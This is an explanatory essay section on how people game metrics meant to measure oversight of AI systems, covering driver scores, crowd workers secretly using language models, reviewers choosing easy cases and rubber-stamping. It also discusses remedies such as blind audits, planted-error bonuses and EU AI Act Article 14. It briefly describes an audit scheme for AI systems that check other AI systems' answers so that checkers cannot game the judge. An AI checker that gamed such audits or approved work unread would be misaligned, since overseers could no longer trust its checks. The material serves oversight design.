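Some scores combine several kinds of behaviour that usually go with good results, so people can learn to produce the behaviour without the results. Tesla introduced its Safety Score in 2021 to decide which owners could try a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. Drivers with a perfect 100 got access first. Tesla was therefore choosing people to supervise software based mostly on how they drove by hand.

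Tesla published the formula. The original version estimated a collision rate F from five measurements and turned it into a score:

$$F = 0.683 \times 1.0145^{w} \times 1.127^{b} \times 1.020^{t} \times 1.0014^{u} \times 1.317^{d}$$

$$\text{score} = 115.4 - 22.5F$$

In this formula, w is the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 miles, b is the percentage of braking that is hard, t is the percentage of turning that is aggressive, u is the percentage of time spent following too closely, and d records whether the car switched off its driver assistance because the driver ignored warnings. A driver with zero for all five scores 100. If 5% of her braking is hard and the rest are zero, she scores 87.

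Hard braking often means that a driver noticed a danger late, so it is a reasonable predictor of crashes. But when a light turns yellow or a cyclist swerves, braking hard may be the safest response. A driver can protect her score by going through the light instead. She can also make up for a bad day by driving more miles, because Tesla weighted daily scores by distance when averaging them. If she scored 87 over 100 miles and then 100 over 300 miles on an empty motorway, her average would rise to about 97.

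In late 2021, some Tesla owners said online that they had gone through yellow lights or rolled past stop signs to avoid braking hard, and others said they had driven around at night to collect clean miles. These accounts are anecdotes, but they are plausible because both tactics would raise a driver's score under the formula. Tesla's finance chief, Zachary Kirkhorn, told investors in October 2021 that customers using the score were about 30% less likely to crash than those who weren't. That comparison is also weak evidence, because drivers chose whether to take part and careful drivers had more reason to. The owners and Kirkhorn could both be right if some people drove more gently overall but ran the occasional yellow light. In November 2022, Tesla opened the software to all North American buyers regardless of their score.

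A worker whose score depends on another person's judgement can try to influence that person. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, The Verge, 2019) described Facebook moderators in Arizona whose accuracy score depended on whether an auditor agreed with a sample of their decisions. A former auditor said that moderators confronted him to get marks reversed, and that some threatened him. A moderator who wins such an argument raises her score without changing how she handles the next post. But auditors make mistakes, so a manager can't treat every appeal as gaming.

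### Handing the check to another AI

A person paid to provide human judgement can pass the task to an AI system and submit its answer as her own. She finishes faster, and the answer may look better than one she would have written in the same time.

Some crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a fixed amount per task, appear to use language models to do the work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked a few dozen workers to summarise medical research abstracts. The researchers recorded keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognise text from a language model, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used one.

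A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* by Veselovsky and colleagues, put the rate at about 30% when the instructions didn't mention language models. Asking workers not to use them, and making it harder to copy and paste the text, cut the rate by about half. All these figures depend on how accurate the detection was, because the researchers couldn't observe directly who had used a model. In a separate survey, reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants on a research platform admitted using language models to help answer open questions. People may under-report this because admitting it could lose them work.

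In all three studies, roughly a third of people did this when the task was writing. We can't tell from these studies how often people do it when the task is to check an AI's output. Someone who only has to click "right" or "wrong" would save no typing by using a language model, but could save a lot of reading. People in the first two studies also had the language models of 2023, and better models should be more tempting. None of the studies varied a pace display, but crowd workers earn more per hour if they finish sooner, so the results are evidence about what people do when speed is rewarded.

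Whether using a language model counts as gaming depends on what the employer wanted. When the instructions didn't mention language models, workers who used one broke no rule, and the follow-up found that their summaries were of high quality. Asking workers not to use a model led to summaries with less of the essential information. But the summaries written with language models were also more alike. If a company collects human judgements to find out where its AI is wrong, answers from a similar AI are much less useful.

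Suppose the claims machine is wrong on five recommendations in 100, and the reviewer secretly pastes each file into a second AI system that catches 80% of errors. If the two systems fail independently, one error will escape on average. If the second system makes the same mistake as the first in half of the five cases, and catches 80% of the remaining errors, three will escape. The reviewer may still catch more errors this way than by skimming, but the insurer will believe that a person has checked the claims and may therefore give the machine more authority. Patients' medical records will also have gone to a system the insurer knows nothing about.

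### Choosing easy cases

A reviewer who can choose her cases can clear more of them by picking the quick ones. For example, two reviewers might share a daily queue of 384 dental claims that take a minute each and 96 surgery claims that take six minutes each. If they split both kinds evenly, each clears 240 claims in a 480-minute day. If one takes all the dental claims and 16 surgery claims, she clears 400, while her colleague works just as long and clears 80. The office finishes 480 claims either way. A ranking by claims cleared would put the first reviewer far ahead, and if a manager rewarded her for it, surgery claims would soon pile up.

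Hospitals provide the best evidence that professionals choose in this way. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018) analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists, who were supposed to read images in a set order. The doctors often grouped similar images or moved up those they expected to finish quickly. Because the system assigned images to doctors at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of these choices. Departing from the set order lowered productivity, and taking the shortest cases first was especially harmful. Choosing from the queue takes time that a doctor could spend reading images.

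KC, Staats and colleagues (2020), in *Task Selection and Workload*, found a similar preference in six years of data from a hospital emergency department, where physicians were more likely to choose easier patients when they had more work waiting. This preference was associated with lower throughput once the researchers adjusted for the complexity of the cases, although before that adjustment it appeared to raise the number of patients treated per shift. Doctors who took more easy cases also learned less from their work.

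These effects were measured in large samples, so they are much stronger evidence than the anecdotes about leaderboards. But the studies measured doctors' preference for easy cases and did not test whether the doctors were trying to improve a figure. The emergency physicians' choices varied with workload, which relief at finishing something would explain at least as well as gaming would.

Neither study involved an AI system. Reviewers of AI output may find it easier to pick the quick cases, because the figure beside each one shows which are high-confidence. A reviewer who sorts her queue by confidence and starts at 99% can approve dozens of claims in the time a colleague takes to finish one hard file. It is much less clear whether reviewers or content moderators actually do this, and many systems prevent it by assigning each person's next case automatically.

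A related trick is to split one large piece of work into several small ones. He and colleagues looked for this in their code-review study but did not find it, perhaps because the developers could instead raise their counts by having AI write more code.

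## Ways of measuring oversight that are harder to game

An overseer can improve most of the figures in the previous section without checking anything. To avoid this, an employer can measure the errors she missed, make it less rewarding to approve work without reading it, or stop using the figure to judge her. The table lists six ways to do this, using the claims reviewer as an example.

| Remedy | What the insurer measures | What the reviewer sees |
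|---|---|---|
| Blind audit | Errors in a random sample of claims she approved | The files she got wrong, after the audit |
| Paired figures | Her time per claim, together with her edits or missed errors | Both figures or neither |
| Bonus for planted errors | How many planted errors she catches | The size of the bonus and how often the insurer plants errors |
| Speed figures for staffing only | Time per claim across the whole office | Nothing about her own pace |
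| Minimum viewing time | How long she has had the file open | An "approve" button that doesn't work until the time is up |
| Team results | Errors the whole team missed | The team's figure |

### Blind audits of approved claims

In a blind audit, experts re-examine finished claims without knowing who approved them or what the machine recommended. Lijo proposes blind audits of finished work to compare people who work with and without AI. Blinding also matters when auditing the claims reviewer's decisions, because experts who saw the machine's recommendation and her approval might be tempted to agree, as she was.

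Suppose the experts audit k random approvals and find no errors. With 95% confidence, the share of all her approvals that contain an error is then at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

The approximation is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because a surgeon with no complications in 30 operations could still have a true complication rate of about 10%. To show that a reviewer misses an error in fewer than 1% of approvals, the experts need to audit 299 of that reviewer's approvals and find no errors. At ten minutes per audit, that takes about 50 hours per reviewer.

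If the experts find one error in the sample, they need 473 audits instead of 299 to support the same conclusion, and with two errors they need 628. If they notice only 80% of errors, they need 373 clean audits. A good reviewer will also often fail. If 0.5% of her approvals contain an error, half the permitted rate, the experts will find no errors in 299 audits only about 22% of the time.

A reviewer who reads nothing is much easier to expose while the machine still makes many mistakes. If Ann approves every claim unread and the machine is wrong on 5% of them, the experts have a 95% chance of finding an error within 59 audits. But if the machine is wrong on only 0.5% of claims, Ann meets the 1% standard without opening a file. The audit measures the combined accuracy of the machine and the reviewer, so an insurer can use it to check whether approvals are safe, but not whether the reviewer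 made them safer.

A reviewer can game an audit if she can guess which claims the experts will choose. If they always pick expensive ones, she can read those and skim the rest. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) offers a rule for preventing this when training AI systems to check other AI systems' answers. A judge receives every answer the checking system flags as wrong and a random share of the answers it lets through. The random draw happens after the checking system has decided, and neither system can see it. An insurer could choose its audit sample the same way, but it would also have to audit some rejections. Otherwise, a reviewer could avoid wrong approvals by rejecting every doubtful claim.

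The sampling arithmetic holds for any reviewer, as long as the sample is random. But it doesn't predict whether people will check more when they expect an audit, and none of the experiments in earlier sections tested blind audits on overseers. In the flight simulations, which are the closest evidence, accountability helped students but made no significant difference to professional pilots.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

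Override rates don't show how many wrong recommendations a reviewer catches, but an insurer may use them instead of paying for audits because it already has them. Suppose two more fictional reviewers, Faye and Georg, each get 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each reject 60. Their override rates are the same even if one catches more of the errors than the other.

| | Faye | Georg |
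|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 6% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 15 | 55 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 5 | 45 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 20 | 100 |

The machine alone would have made 50 wrong decisions. Faye cuts that number to 20, and Georg raises it to 100. If Georg had rejected 60 claims at random, there would have been 104 wrong decisions on average, so his judgement is barely better than chance. Gaube and colleagues count this kind of damage as part of the problem, since in their framework good oversight reduces the risks from human intervention as well as those from the AI.

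A higher override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is making more rejections like Faye's or more like Georg's. A lower rate is as ambiguous. If the vendor cut the machine's errors from 5% of claims to 1%, and Faye stayed as careful as before, her override rate would fall from 6% to about 2.5%. A manager who had set a minimum of 5% would then be asking her to reject correct recommendations.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking how often people reject or correct a model's outputs, their reasons, and the time they spend. It warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily good and that employers should combine such figures with reviews of individual cases. For Faye and Georg, experts could start by checking the rejections, and would confirm 75% of hers and 8% of his. But a reviewer could game this measure too, scoring 100% by rejecting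 only the one glaring error in her queue. The experts would also have to audit approvals to find the errors she let through.

### Pairing a figure with one that exposes it

A throughput figure is less misleading when shown with a count of the errors that reviewers missed. Managers can then use Lijo's break-even defect cost to weigh the time saved against the extra errors. In the section on supervising a machine, Emil averaged 41 seconds per claim and Dora 52, and errors remained in 3% of the claims he approved and 1% of those she approved. Emil saves 11 seconds per claim but lets through two more errors per 100, so his speed is worthwhile only if the insurer can correct a wrong decision in less than about nine minutes. A manager who saw only the times would prefer him. However, the two figures together are only as reliable as the weaker one, and accuracy scores from small audits are noisy.

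A cheaper kind of pairing uses only what the software records. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, propose one for AI systems that draft medical notes. Both work for Knowtex, a company that sells such a system. A clinician reads the draft, changes what is wrong and signs it into the patient's record. Kang and Zhang's main figure, which they call effort reduction, is the share of the draft that survives:

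$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{amount of the draft that the clinician keeps}}{\text{length of the draft}}$$

Knowtex's retention rate was 97.99% across more than a million signed notes. The drafts may have been excellent, or clinicians may have signed them without reading. Kang and Zhang therefore propose also measuring active review time, and treat high retention with near-zero review time as a sign of rubber-stamping.

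The time a doctor keeps a note open before signing it is a sensible measure, but it can only give good evidence that she didn't read the whole note. She would have to read 7,500 words a minute to finish a 500-word note in four seconds. If she signs after two minutes, she may have read it or answered the telephone. Counting scrolling and clicks instead would make faking harder, though a doctor who knows about the measure can scroll through a note without reading it.

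*KnowBench* reports no review times, so it cannot show whether the warning sign works. A validation study would audit both flagged and unflagged notes and check whether the flagged ones contain more errors. Knowtex audits the factual accuracy of some signed notes, but keeps the results internal. Kang and Zhang acknowledge that they withhold the share of drafts that clinicians eventually signed, and that some of the retained text may be standard wording or material carried over from the patient's last visit.

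Their proposal does guard against two easy tricks. Counting formatting changes separately from content changes makes it harder for a clinician to look careful by moving a heading. They also want vendors to report what share of the finished note the AI wrote, because a vendor could otherwise raise its score with very short drafts. If the AI drafts 100 words and the doctor keeps 98 but adds 200 of her own, effort reduction is 98%, yet the AI wrote only a third of the note. Kang and Zhang don't publish that share for Knowtex.

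Duolingo's dashboard, described in the first section, can pair review speed with accuracy on questions with known answers. Von Davier and colleagues also have two people review each test question for fairness and bias, and measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If Ann approves every claim and Carla approves 94% of the same claims, they agree on 94% of them, but their kappa is zero. If two careless reviewers both approve everything, they agree perfectly, but kappa is undefined.

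### Paying for errors the employer has planted

As the section on gaming explained, a bonus for catching the machine's real errors becomes ruinously expensive as the machine improves. The proof by Yin and colleagues also covers random spot checks of ordinary work, so a blind audit of real claims doesn't solve this problem. They propose paying overseers to catch planted errors instead.

In their model, a person chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 for each task. She catches an error with probability q(e), and her effort has a cost c(e). Each extra bit of effort catches fewer additional errors than the last, and costs at least as much. On a random share ρ of tasks, the employer makes the AI give a wrong answer and pays a bonus b if the person corrects it. She will raise her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it brings in:

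$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e^*) = c'(e^*)$$

Here μ(b) is how much she values the bonus. The AI's own error rate is not in the equation, because the employer decides how many planted errors there are. In the simplest version, where q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2 and she doesn't mind risk, her effort is ρb, so an employer who plants half as many errors can get the same effort by doubling the bonus.

The reviewer in the section on gaming earns 10 cents per claim. If the insurer pays her a bonus for each real error she catches, the bonus has to exceed $20 before she checks anything when the machine errs on 1% of claims, and $200 when it errs on 0.1%. If the insurer instead plants errors in 4% of her claims and pays only for catching those, the bonus has to exceed $5 at both error rates.

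Yin and colleagues guarantee that a rational person will make at least some minimum effort on every task, however accurate the AI becomes. This holds only if the bonus is large enough. Their theorem as worded allows a bonus of zero, which would motivate no effort, and a bonus of $4 would motivate none from the claims reviewer.

The model also assumes that she knows how often the employer plants errors and how her effort affects her chances of catching one, that she cares only about pay and effort, and that she chooses her effort before she can tell whether a claim is planted. If she can spot the planted claims, a problem discussed in the section on rankings, she can collect the bonuses and approve everything else unread.

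She could also collect every bonus by rejecting everything, as she could with a bonus for real errors, so an insurer would need to penalise false alarms. Yin and colleagues' formula doesn't include such a penalty, because in their model a person never changes a correct answer.

The experiments used an existing political survey and a set of protein data, and calculated human effort from the formula instead of testing the scheme on people. The scheme appeared to cut the cost of an equally precise statistical estimate by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the protein data. These savings show how useful the scheme would be if people behaved as the model assumes.

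### Keeping speed figures for staffing

An insurer needs to know how long reviews take to decide how many reviewers to hire, but it doesn't need to show each reviewer her own pace or let her manager see it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, as one of its principles for designing oversight, that overriding the machine should not harm a reviewer's career under a throughput metric. Keeping individual speeds out of appraisals is a direct way to follow that principle, since overriding usually takes longer than approving.

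The gas-utility experiment by Bernstein and Li is the best evidence on withholding performance figures. Mechanics without direct access to their own figures logged more nonproductive time than those with it, so an employer that hides figures may lose a little efficiency. But supervisors still saw the mechanics' figures, so the experiment tested a weaker remedy than hiding individual speeds from everyone who judges a reviewer. It also didn't involve overseeing a machine.

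A planner can also make serious mistakes with speed figures that nobody has gamed. Suppose 24 reviewers each work 480 minutes a day and average 41 seconds per claim because they are skimming. A planner who assumes a claim needs 41 seconds will send them about 16,900 claims a day. If a proper check takes two minutes, they have time for only 5,760. The planner should base staffing on the time taken in a sample of reviews that caught their planted errors, rather than on the office average. Reviewers who know this can still game the figure by working slowly during the sample, so that the insurer hires more people.

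Even an accurate figure doesn't help if the insurer lets the queue grow anyway. Naito proposes controlling the amount of work that enters review, so that it never exceeds what accountable people can examine. The scheme puts a price on reviewers' time and doesn't judge whether an output is correct or whether the sender used AI in good faith. Naito argues that more accurate models, more reviewers, automated checking and disclosure rules may each help but don't limit how fast the load grows. To limit the load, an insurer would have to make patients wait or pay some claims without review, but a manager would have to make that decision openly.

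### Minimum viewing times and team results

A minimum viewing time reduces the time a reviewer saves by approving a claim unread. If checking a recommendation takes two minutes and approving it takes two seconds, she saves 118 seconds by skipping the check. If the "approve" button stays inactive for a minute, she saves only 60. She might use the wait to read the file, or she might open another window. None of the experiments in earlier sections imposed such a delay on overseers. The patent study showed that examiners made worse decisions with less time, but this may not tell us how a forced delay would work, because allowing an examiner more hours is different from making a reviewer wait.

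The delay can also take time from the claims that need it most. Suppose a reviewer gets 300 claims a day, and 240 of them are routine dental claims that she can check properly in fifteen seconds each. A one-minute minimum adds 45 seconds to each of these, or three hours a day that she could have spent on surgery claims. The minimum should therefore vary with the type of claim, and her daily workload must be small enough to finish at that pace without working late or leaving claims waiting.

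Individual accuracy scores are noisy, and reporting errors by team means that no reviewer gets a warning because of one unlucky claim. An insurer with 24 reviewers would need about 1,200 hours of expert time to carry out 299 audits on each of them. It can do 299 audits across the whole office in about 50 hours, and if none finds an error, it can be confident that the office's average error rate is below 1%.

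The average can hide a reviewer who does nothing. If the machine errs on 5% of claims, Ann lets through all of those errors by doing nothing. If the other 23 reviewers let through errors on only 0.5% of claims, the office's average is about 0.7%, which meets the standard. Ann has little reason to change, because she would do all the extra reading and improve the team's figure by only a fifth of a percentage point. Her colleagues might press her to do better, but if the insurer also publishes the team's speed, they might press the slowest and most careful reader to hurry.

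The experiments on rankings don't settle which effect would be stronger, because they showed people how individuals compared and none tested reporting only a team total. An insurer could avoid part of the problem by sending each reviewer the files in which the experts found her mistakes, without turning them into a score. She would still learn what she missed, but her manager couldn't use a score to rank her.

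### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the relevant article as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable an overseer to:

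- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

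Article 14 doesn't mention figures on the overseer's speed, output or override rate, so it neither requires nor forbids a counter of cleared cases. It also sets no minimum time for a review. An accuracy figure might help an overseer understand a system's limits, but the article doesn't require one.

A harsh throughput target could still conflict with the purpose of Article 14. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that "effective" oversight requires more than a person who approves the machine's outputs without scrutiny. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system. It adds that Article 26 places the operational duties on the organisation using the system, which must assign competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. On these readings, an employer whose target leaves eight seconds for a forty-page file would have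 trouble calling its oversight effective. This is an inference, since neither article mentions targets. Because the employer often builds its own productivity dashboard, a provider could meet its design duties and still have no control over the figures an overseer sees.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the part of the Act containing Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring tools. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by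 AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a published standard is legally presumed to comply, so a standard on human oversight could fill in what Article 14 leaves open about performance figures. In May 2026, draft standards on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management were out for public comment, and most of the others were still in preparation, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

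*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says that until late 2027, contracts will determine whether the human check on a system is real, if anything does. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but *Constitutive vs. Corrective* interprets that restriction as applying only when no human took part in the decision. A company that buys an AI review service and wants more than a human's participation would have to write that into the contract, for example by reserving the right to pick approved cases at random for its own experts to check.
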